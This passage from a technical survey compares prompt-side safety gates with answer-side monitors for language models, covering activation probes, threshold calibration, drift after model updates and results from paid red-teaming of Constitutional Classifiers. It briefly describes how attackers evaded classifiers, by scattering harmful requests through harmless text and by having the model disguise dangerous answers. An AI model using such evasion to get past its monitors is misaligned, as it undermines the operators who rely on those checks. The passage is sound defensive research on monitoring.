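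These figures count attack prompts, and many such prompts would not have produced anything dangerous. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

### High AUROC and few detections

The averages also hide attack families that a detector misses almost completely. On Vicuna, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.885 for one family but detected none of its prompts at the 5% threshold. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for the same family but detected 0.2% of its prompts. In 11 of the 16 pairings of four detectors with four models, at least one sizeable family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%.

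This can happen when a family's prompts resemble each other so closely that nearly all their scores fall just below the threshold. For MTK on Llama 2, detection of this family increased from 11% to 100% when the over-refusal rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

An operator might respond by adding examples of the missed family to the detector's reference data. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 malicious prompts with such examples. On Llama 3, detection of the family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, detection of the family fell from 44% to 32%, and the average for the others fell from 47% to 9.5%. MTK depends on individual reference prompts more directly than a linear probe does, but a probe retrained on a new attack still needs to be retested on the old ones.

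Gao found a similar gap in the tests on a software agent. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed a malicious instruction, and at a 10% threshold it detected only four. Part of the gap may arise because the AUROC compares single runs, whereas the alarm rates count cases of up to ten runs each, and a case counts as flagged if any of its runs raises an alarm.

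Two other monitors in the same test, both with an AUROC of about 0.80, exceeded the 10% false alarm rate their thresholds were set for. The one that used activations alone reached 18.7%, and the one that combined activations with text features reached 20.0%. If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution, a rate of 18.7% or more would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time. A monitor that used only text features also reached 20.0%, so the problem was not specific to activations.

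A new threshold may correct a false alarm rate that is off target, but poor detection at the intended rate requires a better probe.

### When the developer updates the model

Updating a model changes its activations even when the requests stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on one version of a model, set the threshold to refuse 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both, unchanged, to the next version. The over-refusal rate at least doubled in eight of their first nine comparisons, most of which were between a base model and its chat version. The worst case was Mistral 7B, where the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

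Few operators would keep a base model's probe for a chat model. Eight of nine further comparisons were more realistic because they were between versions of instruction-tuned models, and the rate doubled or halved in only two of those eight. In one of the two, between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral 7B Instruct, the gate came to refuse almost no harmless prompts and its detection rate fell from 74% to 37%, though the AUROC again barely changed.

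A model update may move all of a probe's scores in the same direction, which can preserve their ranking but change how many harmless prompts exceed the threshold. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that 1% of them exceed lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If every score rises by one standard deviation, 9.2% of harmless prompts exceed the threshold and the AUROC stays the same. If the spread of harmless scores also grows by a fifth, 13% exceed it. Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and spread accounted for the new over-refusal rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 tests.

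An operator can therefore check an update with little effort by running the stored harmless prompts through the new model and estimating the over-refusal rate from the mean and standard deviation of their scores. Counting the prompts above the threshold is more direct, but with 1,000 prompts and a 1% limit the count is only about ten and therefore noisy. The estimate flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, while a check for a drop in AUROC flagged only 2% of them. The estimate also cleared 90% of the other cases. Setting a new threshold on stored harmless prompts required no new labels and brought the rate back to its target in all nine of the first comparisons.

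Some updates also damage the ranking. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested unchanged probes on two models after routine changes. Storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory reduced the AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning with small add-on weights did so in 43% to 54% of cases.

Duan repaired the probes by learning a map from the new activations back to the old ones, which only requires running the same unlabelled prompts through both models. A case counted as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUROC or exceeded 0.70, a lenient standard that all 111 damaged cases met. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map, and with one of them the over-refusal rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. The operator therefore has to set the threshold again after such a repair.

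### Which token survives fine-tuning

Duan used the activations at the last token of the whole formatted prompt, which is part of the chat template. The results of Cao and colleagues suggest this is a poor choice for a model that will be fine-tuned. They fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data such as everyday instructions and maths problems, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. These versions produced the miss rates given earlier, a median of 39% at the template's last token and at most 3% at the request's last token.

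The failure at the template's last token is hard to notice because a check on stored harmless prompts would not reveal it. Harmful requests drifted towards the harmless side, but harmless requests stayed where they were, and no harmless request crossed the threshold in any of the 138 versions.

The requests that the model had started to comply with drifted furthest. On a scale where 0 is the original average for harmless requests and 1 is the original average for harmful ones, their median position was 0.39 at the template's last token and 0.95 at the request's last token. The template probe therefore tends to miss the requests that the model no longer refuses, which are the most important ones for a gate to catch.

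The 3% figure applies only to requests from the same sources as the training data. Even before any fine-tuning, the request probe, which is applied at the request's last token, caught only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from other collections at its original threshold. The template probe caught 97% to 99% of them, but it also flagged 47% to 83% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, which only sound harmful. The request probe flagged 1% to 6% of those prompts.

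If a model will be fine-tuned, the probe should therefore use the request's last token, with a threshold set on prompts like those the service receives. The operator should store both harmful and harmless prompts and score them after every update. This check is needed whichever tokens the probe uses, because Shire and Kim averaged over the user's tokens and left out the template in nearly all of their later comparisons, and some thresholds still failed.

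The template's last token can still serve as a quick test of how much fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals. Among fine-tuned versions of the same model, the loss of separation at that token closely tracked the weakening of refusals, and measuring it requires no generated answers.

### Recalibrating on recent traffic

When harmless traffic changes, the simplest fix is to recalibrate the threshold on recent requests. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) covers a more gradual approach, in which each calibration example has a fixed weight and older examples can count for less. The loss of coverage is then at most a weighted average of total-variation distances, one for each calibration example. Each distance measures how much the distribution of the scores would change if that example and the new one swapped places. Giving old examples little weight helps the threshold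 follow changes but leaves less data to set it with.

Recent traffic has no labels, and treating all of it as harmless is risky. Suppose the operator always sets the threshold so that the gate refuses the highest-scoring 1% of recent requests. If an attack campaign raises the harmful share to 5% of traffic, the threshold would rise, and the gate could stop at most a fifth of the harmful requests.

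Only the highest-scoring requests need labels. With 10,000 recent requests and a limit of 1%, a reviewer can start at the highest score and work down to about the hundredth harmless request. In the running example, the reviewer reads about 110 requests, because the sample contains only about ten harmful ones. This method doesn't work for the miss rate, because the harmful requests that the gate misses are scattered among thousands of harmless ones with similar scores.

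### Reweighting the old calibration set

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, keeps the old calibration set and needs only unlabelled recent requests. It assumes that the mix of requests has changed but that the same request would still get the same label. Let $w(x)$ be the ratio of how common a request $x$ is in deployment to how common it was in calibration. The conformal p-value becomes

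$$p(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge s(x)} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_{i} w(x_i)}$$

If all weights are 1, this is the formula from the previous section.

Suppose a threshold refuses the ten highest-scoring of 1,000 harmless calibration prompts, or 1%. Fifty of the 1,000 prompts are about computer security, and the share of such prompts in harmless traffic then rises from 5% to 20%. To match the new traffic, each security prompt gets a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and every other prompt a weight of 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. If eight of the ten refused prompts are about security, the ten weights add up to about 34, so the same threshold would now refuse about 3.4% of harmless requests. The threshold has to rise until the weighted share of refused prompts is back at 1%.

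In practice, the operator has to estimate the weights, often by training a classifier to tell calibration prompts from recent ones and converting its odds into weights. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this on four text safety classifiers, using their internal vectors of 768 to 4,096 numbers and 300 calibration examples. For three of the four, the new classifier separated the two sets perfectly. Every calibration prompt therefore received the same minimum weight of 0.1, so the weights contained no information about the shift.

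Such a perfect separation can appear even when there is no shift. When Leong randomly split one set of prompts in two, the same method reached 94% accuracy on its training data for one safety classifier, but its AUROC on held-out prompts was 0.53, close to chance. Activation vectors are as long as the vectors in that test, so a probe's operator should also test the weighting classifier on held-out prompts.

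Compressing the vectors to 32 numbers first helped when the new traffic consisted of real jailbreak prompts. Conformal coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the true label, rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, with a target of 90%. With 128 numbers, both failed again. These figures are only a rough guide because the calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so more had changed than the method allows for. Weighting also cannot help with requests unlike anything in the calibration set.

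### Adjusting the threshold after each mistake

Adaptive conformal inference needs no estimate of what has changed. It corrects the threshold after each request, using the update rule that *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t)$$

When the limit is on over-refusal, the rule updates the level after each harmless request. The limit is $\alpha$, the level the gate uses for request $t$ is $\alpha_t$, and $e_t$ is 1 if the gate wrongly refuses the request and 0 otherwise. The step size $\gamma$ controls how fast the level moves. With a limit of 1% and $\gamma = 0.005$, each wrongful refusal lowers the level by about 0.5 percentage points, and each harmless request that passes raises it by 0.005 percentage points.

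Adding up the updates over $T$ requests gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The level cannot fall far below zero, because at zero the gate stops refusing. If the level starts at 1%, the gate wrongly refuses at most 102 of the first 10,000 harmless requests. This bound holds for any sequence of requests, exchangeable or not.

But the limit applies only to the long-run average. If the gate wrongly refuses none of the first 9,900 harmless requests, the level rises to about 50%, and the gate could then refuse all of the next 100 without breaking the guarantee.

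A more serious obstacle is that the operator has to learn after each request whether the gate was wrong. This is easy in some applications, such as forecasting token costs, where each cost is known as soon as the model has answered. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) applies the method to these forecasts and reports that it restores coverage when the distribution shifts. But labels for safety classifiers typically do not arrive in real time, as Leong notes, and some harmful answers are never discovered.

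*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) presents a method that chooses among 32 thresholds and needs feedback on about 5% of requests. Its test used a safety classifier whose accuracy fell from 78.5% on plain prompts to 59.1% on adversarial ones. A service with a million requests a day would still need about 50,000 labels a day.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that fixed thresholds exceeded their limits in 60% to 88% of tests under shift. Its adaptive version counts every abstention as zero error, so it can meet the limit overall while the error rate among the answers it gives is far higher, as with the phone-operating agent in the previous section.

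### Alarms for a change in the scores

Even without labels, an operator can check whether the scores have changed. Leong compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and raises an alarm when the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance exceeds a level rarely reached in streams without a shift. The tests covered four classifiers and five kinds of shift, and each shifted stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. In 86.8% of 800 tests, the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream without a shift triggered no alarm. With the 100-score window, the average delay was 40 requests.

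The alarm was this fast because all the traffic changed at once, mostly from harmless to harmful. In simulations where only part of the traffic changed, the method detected the change in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of prompts had shifted. A cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a shift in 4% of prompts but took about 930 requests. In the running example, a tenfold increase in attacks would affect only 0.9% of traffic, well below either share.

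Varied but harmless traffic can also set off the alarm. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including stories and code, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the alarm on representative traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. The cumulative sum had a false alarm rate of 6.6% in one run on mixed traffic and nearly 100% in another, and the reason for the difference is unknown.

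The same alarm can have different causes. Suppose the gate's refusal rate rises from 1.1% to 2% of all requests. Harmful requests may have become eleven times as common, in which case the gate should refuse more under the cost rule. The over-refusal rate may instead have risen from 1% to 1.9%, in which case the threshold is too low. Reading 100 refused requests distinguishes the two cases, because about 50 would be harmful in the first and about five in the second.

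Detecting a rise in missed harm takes many more labels. At the original settings, about one in 9,900 answered requests is harmful. Even if the gate missed every harmful request, the rate would rise only to about one in 1,000, so a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen answered requests might still find none.

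## Comparing the gate with monitoring of the answer

The reviewer in the last example reads answers because missed harm shows up there. An output-side monitor automates this check. Like gates, monitors can be separate text classifiers or can reuse the main model's activations. *Kelp* (2025) briefly surveys monitors that reuse activations, which can run in parallel with the model while it writes.

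### What the request leaves open

A gate has to predict both whether a request is harmful and whether the model will comply with it. A monitor can check the answer itself instead of making these predictions, but only after the model has generated some of it.

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how often the label on a prompt agrees with the label on the answer. They gave about 6,000 prompts, roughly half of them labelled malicious, to seven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Another language model judged whether each of the 41,944 answers complied with a malicious intent, and only 3.66% did. The two labels agreed in 50.46% of cases, barely better than chance.

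Part of this mismatch comes from the labels. In two of the prompt collections, "malicious" means an attempt to override the model's instructions, even if it asks for nothing dangerous. Most of the remaining mismatches are malicious prompts that received safe answers. Mishra and colleagues conclude that rejecting every harmful-looking prompt blocks mostly safe interactions. But many of those safe answers were presumably refusals, and a user loses very little when the gate refuses instead of the model.

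Differences between models are a bigger problem for a gate. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, 159 from exactly one, and only 18 from all seven. An engineer who wants a gate to predict compliance therefore has to collect labels from the model it will protect.

A gate that classified every request correctly would still let through some harmful answers, because a model can respond to a harmless prompt with harmful detail that nobody requested. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compared human severity labels for prompts and their answers. The answer was less harmful than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally harmful in 36% and more harmful in 3%. The 3% includes harmless prompts to which the model added harmful detail.

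### The same classifiers with and without the answer

Mishra and colleagues also tested how well five text classifiers could predict harmful answers on the same data, once from the prompt alone and once from the prompt and the full answer. They report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is the share of flags that are correct, averaged over all detection rates. Random guessing would score about 0.036, the share of answers that are harmful.

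| Classifier, fine-tuned | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, with answer | Flags that are right, prompt only | Flags that are right, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 47% | 64% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 46% | 61% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 7% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 49% | 58% |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 48% | 60% |

All five classifiers did better when given the answer as well as the prompt, but the test put the prompt-only condition at a disadvantage that a real gate would not have. Mishra and colleagues trained them on prompts with answers, then withheld the answers for the prompt-only test. They acknowledge that a classifier trained on prompts alone might do better.

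The data also pool seven models. A classifier that reads only the prompt gives the same verdict for every model, although the correct verdict depends on the model. Even if it flagged exactly the 509 prompts on which some model failed, only about 43% of its flags would be correct, because on average three of the seven models failed on such a prompt. A probe is trained on one model's internal states and can learn that model's weaknesses, so it would not have this problem.

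No one seems to have published this kind of test for probes, training one on prompt activations and another on answer activations with the same labels. The closest is *PGuard* (2026), an Alibaba report on a monitor that reads a model's activations before and during generation. On harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, the monitor's six versions wrongly flagged 6% to 16% of the prompts but only 4% to 7% of the answers. This is not a controlled comparison, because the two stages have separate thresholds.

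Benchmark scores can make checking the prompt look more reliable than checking the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports results for two classifiers of equal size from Astroware AI, one for prompts and one for answers. On the WildGuardTest benchmark, the prompt classifier had an F1 score of 95.9 and the answer classifier 71.9. Each was graded on its own label, and harmful prompts are easier to recognise than harmful answers. A high score on prompts is therefore little evidence of how many harmful answers a gate would prevent.

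### When the first token is too early

A monitor can often judge an answer from its beginning. Given only the first 30% of an answer, the classifiers that Mishra and colleagues tested reached about 85% to 95% of the AUPRC they reached on full answers. Of the harmful answers that *PGuard* caught, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of their length.

These figures may reflect the test data more than the monitors. Most harmful answers in typical collections are harmful from the start. In the first training set that Lenin and colleagues used, only 2.2% of the unsafe answers had any safe text before the harm. A monitor trained on such data can do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer.

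To test whether their monitor did this, they built 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The monitor handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. In the rest, it flagged both answers or neither. Its first alarm on the harmful answers came a median of 40 tokens before the harm began, so it worked largely like a gate applied after generation had started.

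Training on 106,043 further answers, many of which start safely and then turn harmful, reduced the problem. Lenin and colleagues then averaged the weights of the monitor's old and new versions, because the new one alone did worse on ordinary benchmarks. The average F1 score on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6. But in an earlier round, the averaged monitor had a recall of 47.6% for harm that begins partway through an answer, compared with 72.6% for the newly trained version alone.

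*Predict, Don't React* (2026) explicitly links gates and monitors through a system that reads a partial answer and estimates how harmful the likely continuations are. This is the gate's task when none of the answer has been written, and each new token leaves less to predict.

Harm can take much longer to appear in an agent's work than in a single answer. In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied systems that split a research task among roles, such as searching the web and writing the report. Each step looked acceptable, and the harm appeared when the system combined the material. When they ran a harmfulness probe on the activations at each stage, the searching role's activations looked neutral, the research assistant's moved back and forth near the decision boundary, and only the writing role's were consistently on the harmful side.

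The original requests in this experiment were openly harmful, so a gate that read the user's words might have caught them. It could not have done so if the request had been innocent and the harm had come from something the agent found. But an agent calls the model many times, and a gate can run before every call, so checking only the first would be a mistake. The prompt for the writing step normally contains the collected material, which gives the gate much better evidence than the first prompt did.

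When a single model reasons at length, there is no such series of prompts, because everything after the first token is part of one answer. No study seems to have examined when harm becomes detectable in such reasoning. The closest evidence is about predicting wrong answers, which probes on the prompt did less accurately as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer.

Reasoning also causes problems for monitors. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that checking individual tokens gives unstable decisions when evidence of harm builds up gradually, and proposes checking whole sentences instead. Lenin and colleagues trained their monitor only on final answers and left reasoning for a later release. They point out that a model may write several hundred tokens about a harmful request before declining it, and that this text looks quite different from an ordinary answer.

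SentGuard also keeps the user from reading the first half of a harmful answer. It shows each sentence only after it passes the check, while the model writes the next one, so the user sees the answer one sentence late.

### How repeated checks add up

A gate usually makes one decision per request. A monitor may make dozens, and any one of them can stop a harmless answer, so the risk adds up as it does for a person who sends many requests. If each check has a probability $p$ of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

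$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Gao calculates that a false alarm rate of 5% per check becomes 40.1% over ten checks. At that rate, a monitor that checked a 500-token answer every ten tokens would make 50 checks and stop 92% of harmless answers. To stop only 1% of them, it would need a false alarm rate of 0.02% per check.

Real checks are far from independent, since each one covers nearly the same text as the one before. Ten checks with a 5% false alarm rate each would have a combined rate of 5% if they were perfectly correlated, and 50%, the maximum, if their false alarms never coincided. An operator who knows only the rate per check therefore cannot tell where in that range the total lies.

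The solution is to calibrate on complete answers. The operator runs the monitor over each harmless answer in the calibration set, records the highest score for each, and sets the threshold from those scores. Each answer then contributes one score, and the conformal methods described earlier apply. The calibration answers should be about as long as those in real use, because a longer answer gives the monitor more chances to produce a high score. For an agent that makes many calls, the operator should use the highest score from the whole task.

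A monitor can also reduce false alarms by requiring several high scores in a row before it stops an answer. The monitor of Lenin and colleagues assigns each token a probability of harm and stops the answer after one token at 0.975 or above, or two in a row at 0.70 or above. Requiring a long run of high scores instead would raise fewer false alarms, but the monitor could then never stop a harmful answer shorter than that run.

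Checking an answer repeatedly need not produce more false alarms than a gate if the thresholds are suitable. On two collections of ordinary requests, PGuard flagged 3.7% to 5.1% of the prompts, which it scored once each, and 2.3% to 2.8% of the answers, which it scored many times.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

The strongest public evidence about monitors comes from people who were paid to defeat them. Cunningham and colleagues began with a system that had one classifier for the prompt and another that read only the answer. Attackers got past the prompt classifier by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, and past the answer classifier by having the model disguise its answer, for instance by giving dangerous chemicals innocent names. Such an answer can look harmless without the prompt. The disguises also made the model less capable. Two of these attacks reduced Claude Opus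 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

The exchange classifier described at the beginning closes this gap because it evaluates the answer together with the prompt. To reduce the compute this takes, Cunningham and colleagues then built two cascades, in which a lightweight classifier passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more compute. In the first cascade, the lightweight classifier was a small language model. In the final system, it is a linear probe on the main model's activations throughout the exchange.

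In each test, attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained more than five of the eight answers, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Compute, first system = 100 | Production traffic refused |
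|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a split of the 14 vulnerabilities at least this favourable to the final system would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. That calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which they are not, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the rewards and half of the questions between tests. The results do show that the final system is very hard to break, since attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it without finding a universal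 jailbreak, meaning one that gets sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the first cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The final system refuses 0.05% of traffic, slightly more than the exchange classifier or the first cascade. That is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers in 2025, but closer to the 0.073% refused by the rebuilt version of that system in the table. The 0.05% was measured over a month in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. It counts everything the system would have refused, harmful or not, so wrongful refusals make up at most 0.05% of all traffic.

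The 3.5% is relative to the older classifiers' compute, not the main model's. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add about 1% to the compute of Claude Opus 4.0, while the original classifiers added 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues give the first cascade's figures on the conference's poster page, a 5.4-fold reduction in compute and a 0.036% refusal rate. They give the final system's figures in the proceedings abstract, a 40-fold reduction and a 0.05% refusal rate.

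### Training a probe to watch an answer

A probe that runs during generation must score every token, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one later turns harmful. An ordinary loss would train the probe to give that shared text a 50% chance of being harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues solve this in two steps. They first average the probe's raw scores over a rolling window of 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score $\bar z_t$ at each token $t$. They then weight the loss at each token by how harmful the probe already considers it. With $y$ for the label of the exchange and $\ell$ for the usual logistic loss,

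$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

Suppose an exchange has just two averaged scores, −3 near the beginning and +3 near the end, with weights of 0.25% and 99.75%. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is about 0.06. The low score adds almost nothing to it, so the probe can score the beginning as harmless with little penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is about 3.0, nearly all of it from the high score. This large penalty makes sense for a monitor, because one false alarm ends the answer.

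In use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window because it requires storing only one number between tokens. Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with all thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe stopped more attacks than the small classifier from the first cascade and almost as many as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It worked best with activations from all layers, and both the averaging and the weighting improved it. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did.

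These results don't show how well the same probe would work as a gate, because it had access to the answer as well as the prompt.

### Anthropic's study of cheap monitors

An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), tested probes on the prompt alone. It did so because a prompt classifier reads the same text as the main model and can share its computation, and because prompts make up the vast majority of the tokens that such systems process.

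The comparison covered several kinds of classifier trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. Some were separate classifiers that needed between 0.6% and 25% of the main model's compute. The metric was a version of the AUROC that emphasizes false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest separate classifier. The moving-average probe, which Kramár and colleagues later adopted, performed between the classifiers that needed 2% and 9% of the main model's compute. A probe that read the last token after the software appended a question about whether the prompt contains harmful biological information also performed in that range. Retraining only the main model's last layer worked about as well as the separate classifier that needed 25% of the main model's compute.

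The probe certainly uses less compute, but exactly how much less is not public because it depends on confidential details of the model. The study's illustrative figures are 0.1% of the main model's compute for the moving-average probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer.

The study's main weakness is that nobody tried to evade these particular probes. The test prompts included about 2,500 real attacks, but the attackers had aimed them at other models and did not know about the probes. An attacker who could try again after each refusal might find prompts that a particular probe misses. The evidence that prompt-only probes resist attack is much weaker than the evidence for the final monitor, which withstood nearly 200,000 attempts aimed at it.

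### Where the saving comes from

A gate that refuses few requests saves little generation, so any large saving has to come from elsewhere. With all costs as shares of the main model's compute, the net cost of a safety system is

$$C = c_1 + f c_2 - r d$$

Here $c_1$ is the compute needed to check all traffic, $f$ is the share of traffic sent to a second classifier, $c_2$ is the compute that classifier would need to check all traffic, $r$ is the share of requests refused before generation, and $d$ is the share of compute used for generation.

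If the system refuses 0.05% of requests, the saving $rd$ cannot exceed 0.05%, even if generation uses all the compute. Replacing the original classifiers with the final system cuts the compute overhead from 23.7% to about 1%, which saves roughly 450 times as much. Nearly all of the saving comes from not running a second language model on every request.

The figures for the two cascades support this. In the first, the expensive classifier read about 10% of traffic and used about 23% of the compute, or 6.4 of the 27.8 units in the table. In the final system, a similar classifier reads about 5.5% of traffic, which would take 3.5 units at the same rate. The final system's total reported compute is also 3.5 units, so the probe itself uses almost none.

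Cunningham and colleagues also directly estimate how much computation the probe needs. A linear probe on all layers needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or $2Ld$ operations per token for $L$ layers of width $d$ (not the generation share $d$ above). For Google's Gemma 3 27B, they use 46 layers and a width of 4,096, which gives about 377,000 operations. These dimensions look too small, as the model seems to have 62 layers and a width of 5,376, which would give about 667,000. The difference hardly matters, because a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 12,000 times the larger estimate.

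However, counting operations understates the overhead, because the server also has to copy activations, start extra programs on the processor and keep them in step with the main model. On a model with 122 billion parameters, PGuard reduced the server's output by 0.8% to 2.3% after careful engineering. A second large safety model could raise the total cost to 2.7 times that of the main model alone, according to the PGuard report.

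Monitoring the answer can take more or less compute than checking the prompt, depending on the traffic. In the median conversation in Microsoft's 2024 records, the answer would add only 4% to the tokens that a separate classifier reads. With long reasoning, the answer could easily be longer than the prompt. For a probe, the difference in compute is negligible in either case, so saving compute is a weak reason to check only the prompt if the operator has access to the activations.

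### Labels and thresholds

A gate can learn from labelled requests, whereas a monitor needs labelled answers, which a model must first generate. Harmful answers are rare. At most 7% of the malicious prompts in Mishra and colleagues' data produced one. Calibrating a monitor to miss no more than 1% of harmful answers, with 95% confidence, requires 299 harmful examples, which at that rate would take more than 4,000 malicious prompts. An engineer can collect examples faster from models without safety training, but their answers may not resemble the deployed model's.

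People can disagree about whether an answer is harmful even after reading it, so a threshold chosen using their labels depends on their view of harm. In a study by Mishra and colleagues, two people labelled the same 1,050 answers, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 apparent errors by an earlier version of their monitor and attributed 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to differences in policy.

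Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on soft labels, the probabilities that a larger classifier assigned to each exchange, instead of yes-or-no labels. A soft label of 0.7 marks an exchange as borderline. The larger classifier may be poorly calibrated, so the share of such exchanges that are harmful may not be 70%. Yes-or-no labels led to similar performance.

Thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat refused 0.073% of production traffic with the separate classifiers and 0.038% with the exchange classifier. WildChat therefore overestimated refusals in production, whereas the curated prompts in the previous section led to far too many refusals. But the refusal rate on one dataset can also be too low an estimate for another. One version of PGuard flagged 0.4% of the prompts in Alpaca and 7.1% of those in WildChat, though some of the WildChat prompts may have been harmful.

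### Which one holds up better when conditions change

Gates and monitors are vulnerable to different attacks. A new way of wording a harmful request may defeat a gate completely, but the answer still contains the same dangerous instructions, which gives the monitor an advantage. The same was true of the scattered requests that became detectable only once the model started to respond. If the attacker also gets the model to disguise its answer, a monitor that reads only the answer loses this advantage, while one that also reads the prompt keeps more of it.

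Changing the main model affects the gate and the monitor in the opposite way. A text-based gate can keep working unchanged because the requests are the same, but a text-based monitor will receive answers in a different style. That difference can matter. When Lenin and colleagues took the safe and harmful answers in their training pairs from different models, accuracy on matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but the score on ordinary benchmarks improved by only 0.16 points. They suspect that the monitor had partly learned to recognise which model wrote an answer. A monitor that reads activations has to handle both new answers and new activations.

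A monitor's threshold can be as sensitive to the data as a gate's. With one fixed rule, the released HaloGuard monitor wrongly flagged 0% to 27% of safe answers and missed 6% to 30% of harmful ones, depending on the benchmark. Some of this variation comes from different definitions of harm.

No published experiment seems to compare a prompt-only probe with an answer-aware probe on the same model under the same change in traffic. An operator could run one with modest effort by storing the activations for both the prompt and the answer, training one probe on each, and setting both thresholds on the same harmless exchanges. Testing both probes on a new group of users, a new kind of attack and an updated model would show how much of the answer-aware probe's advantage remains after each change.

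## Sending uncertain requests to a second check

A gate does not have to decide every request by itself. It can answer requests with low scores, refuse those with high scores and send the rest to a slower but more accurate classifier before the model writes anything. In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds for this:

$$\text{decision}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{answer} & \text{if } s(x)\le\tau_1\\ \text{ask the second classifier} & \text{if } \tau_1<s(x)<\tau_2\\ \text{refuse} & \text{if } s(x)\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

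Anthropic's production cascade never refuses on the first stage's score alone, so it needs only the lower threshold. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

### When the second check is worth its price

Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient, sending the patient home and ordering a test first. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, derive the probabilities of disease at which a test is worthwhile. Their result applies to a gate if refusing takes the place of treating.

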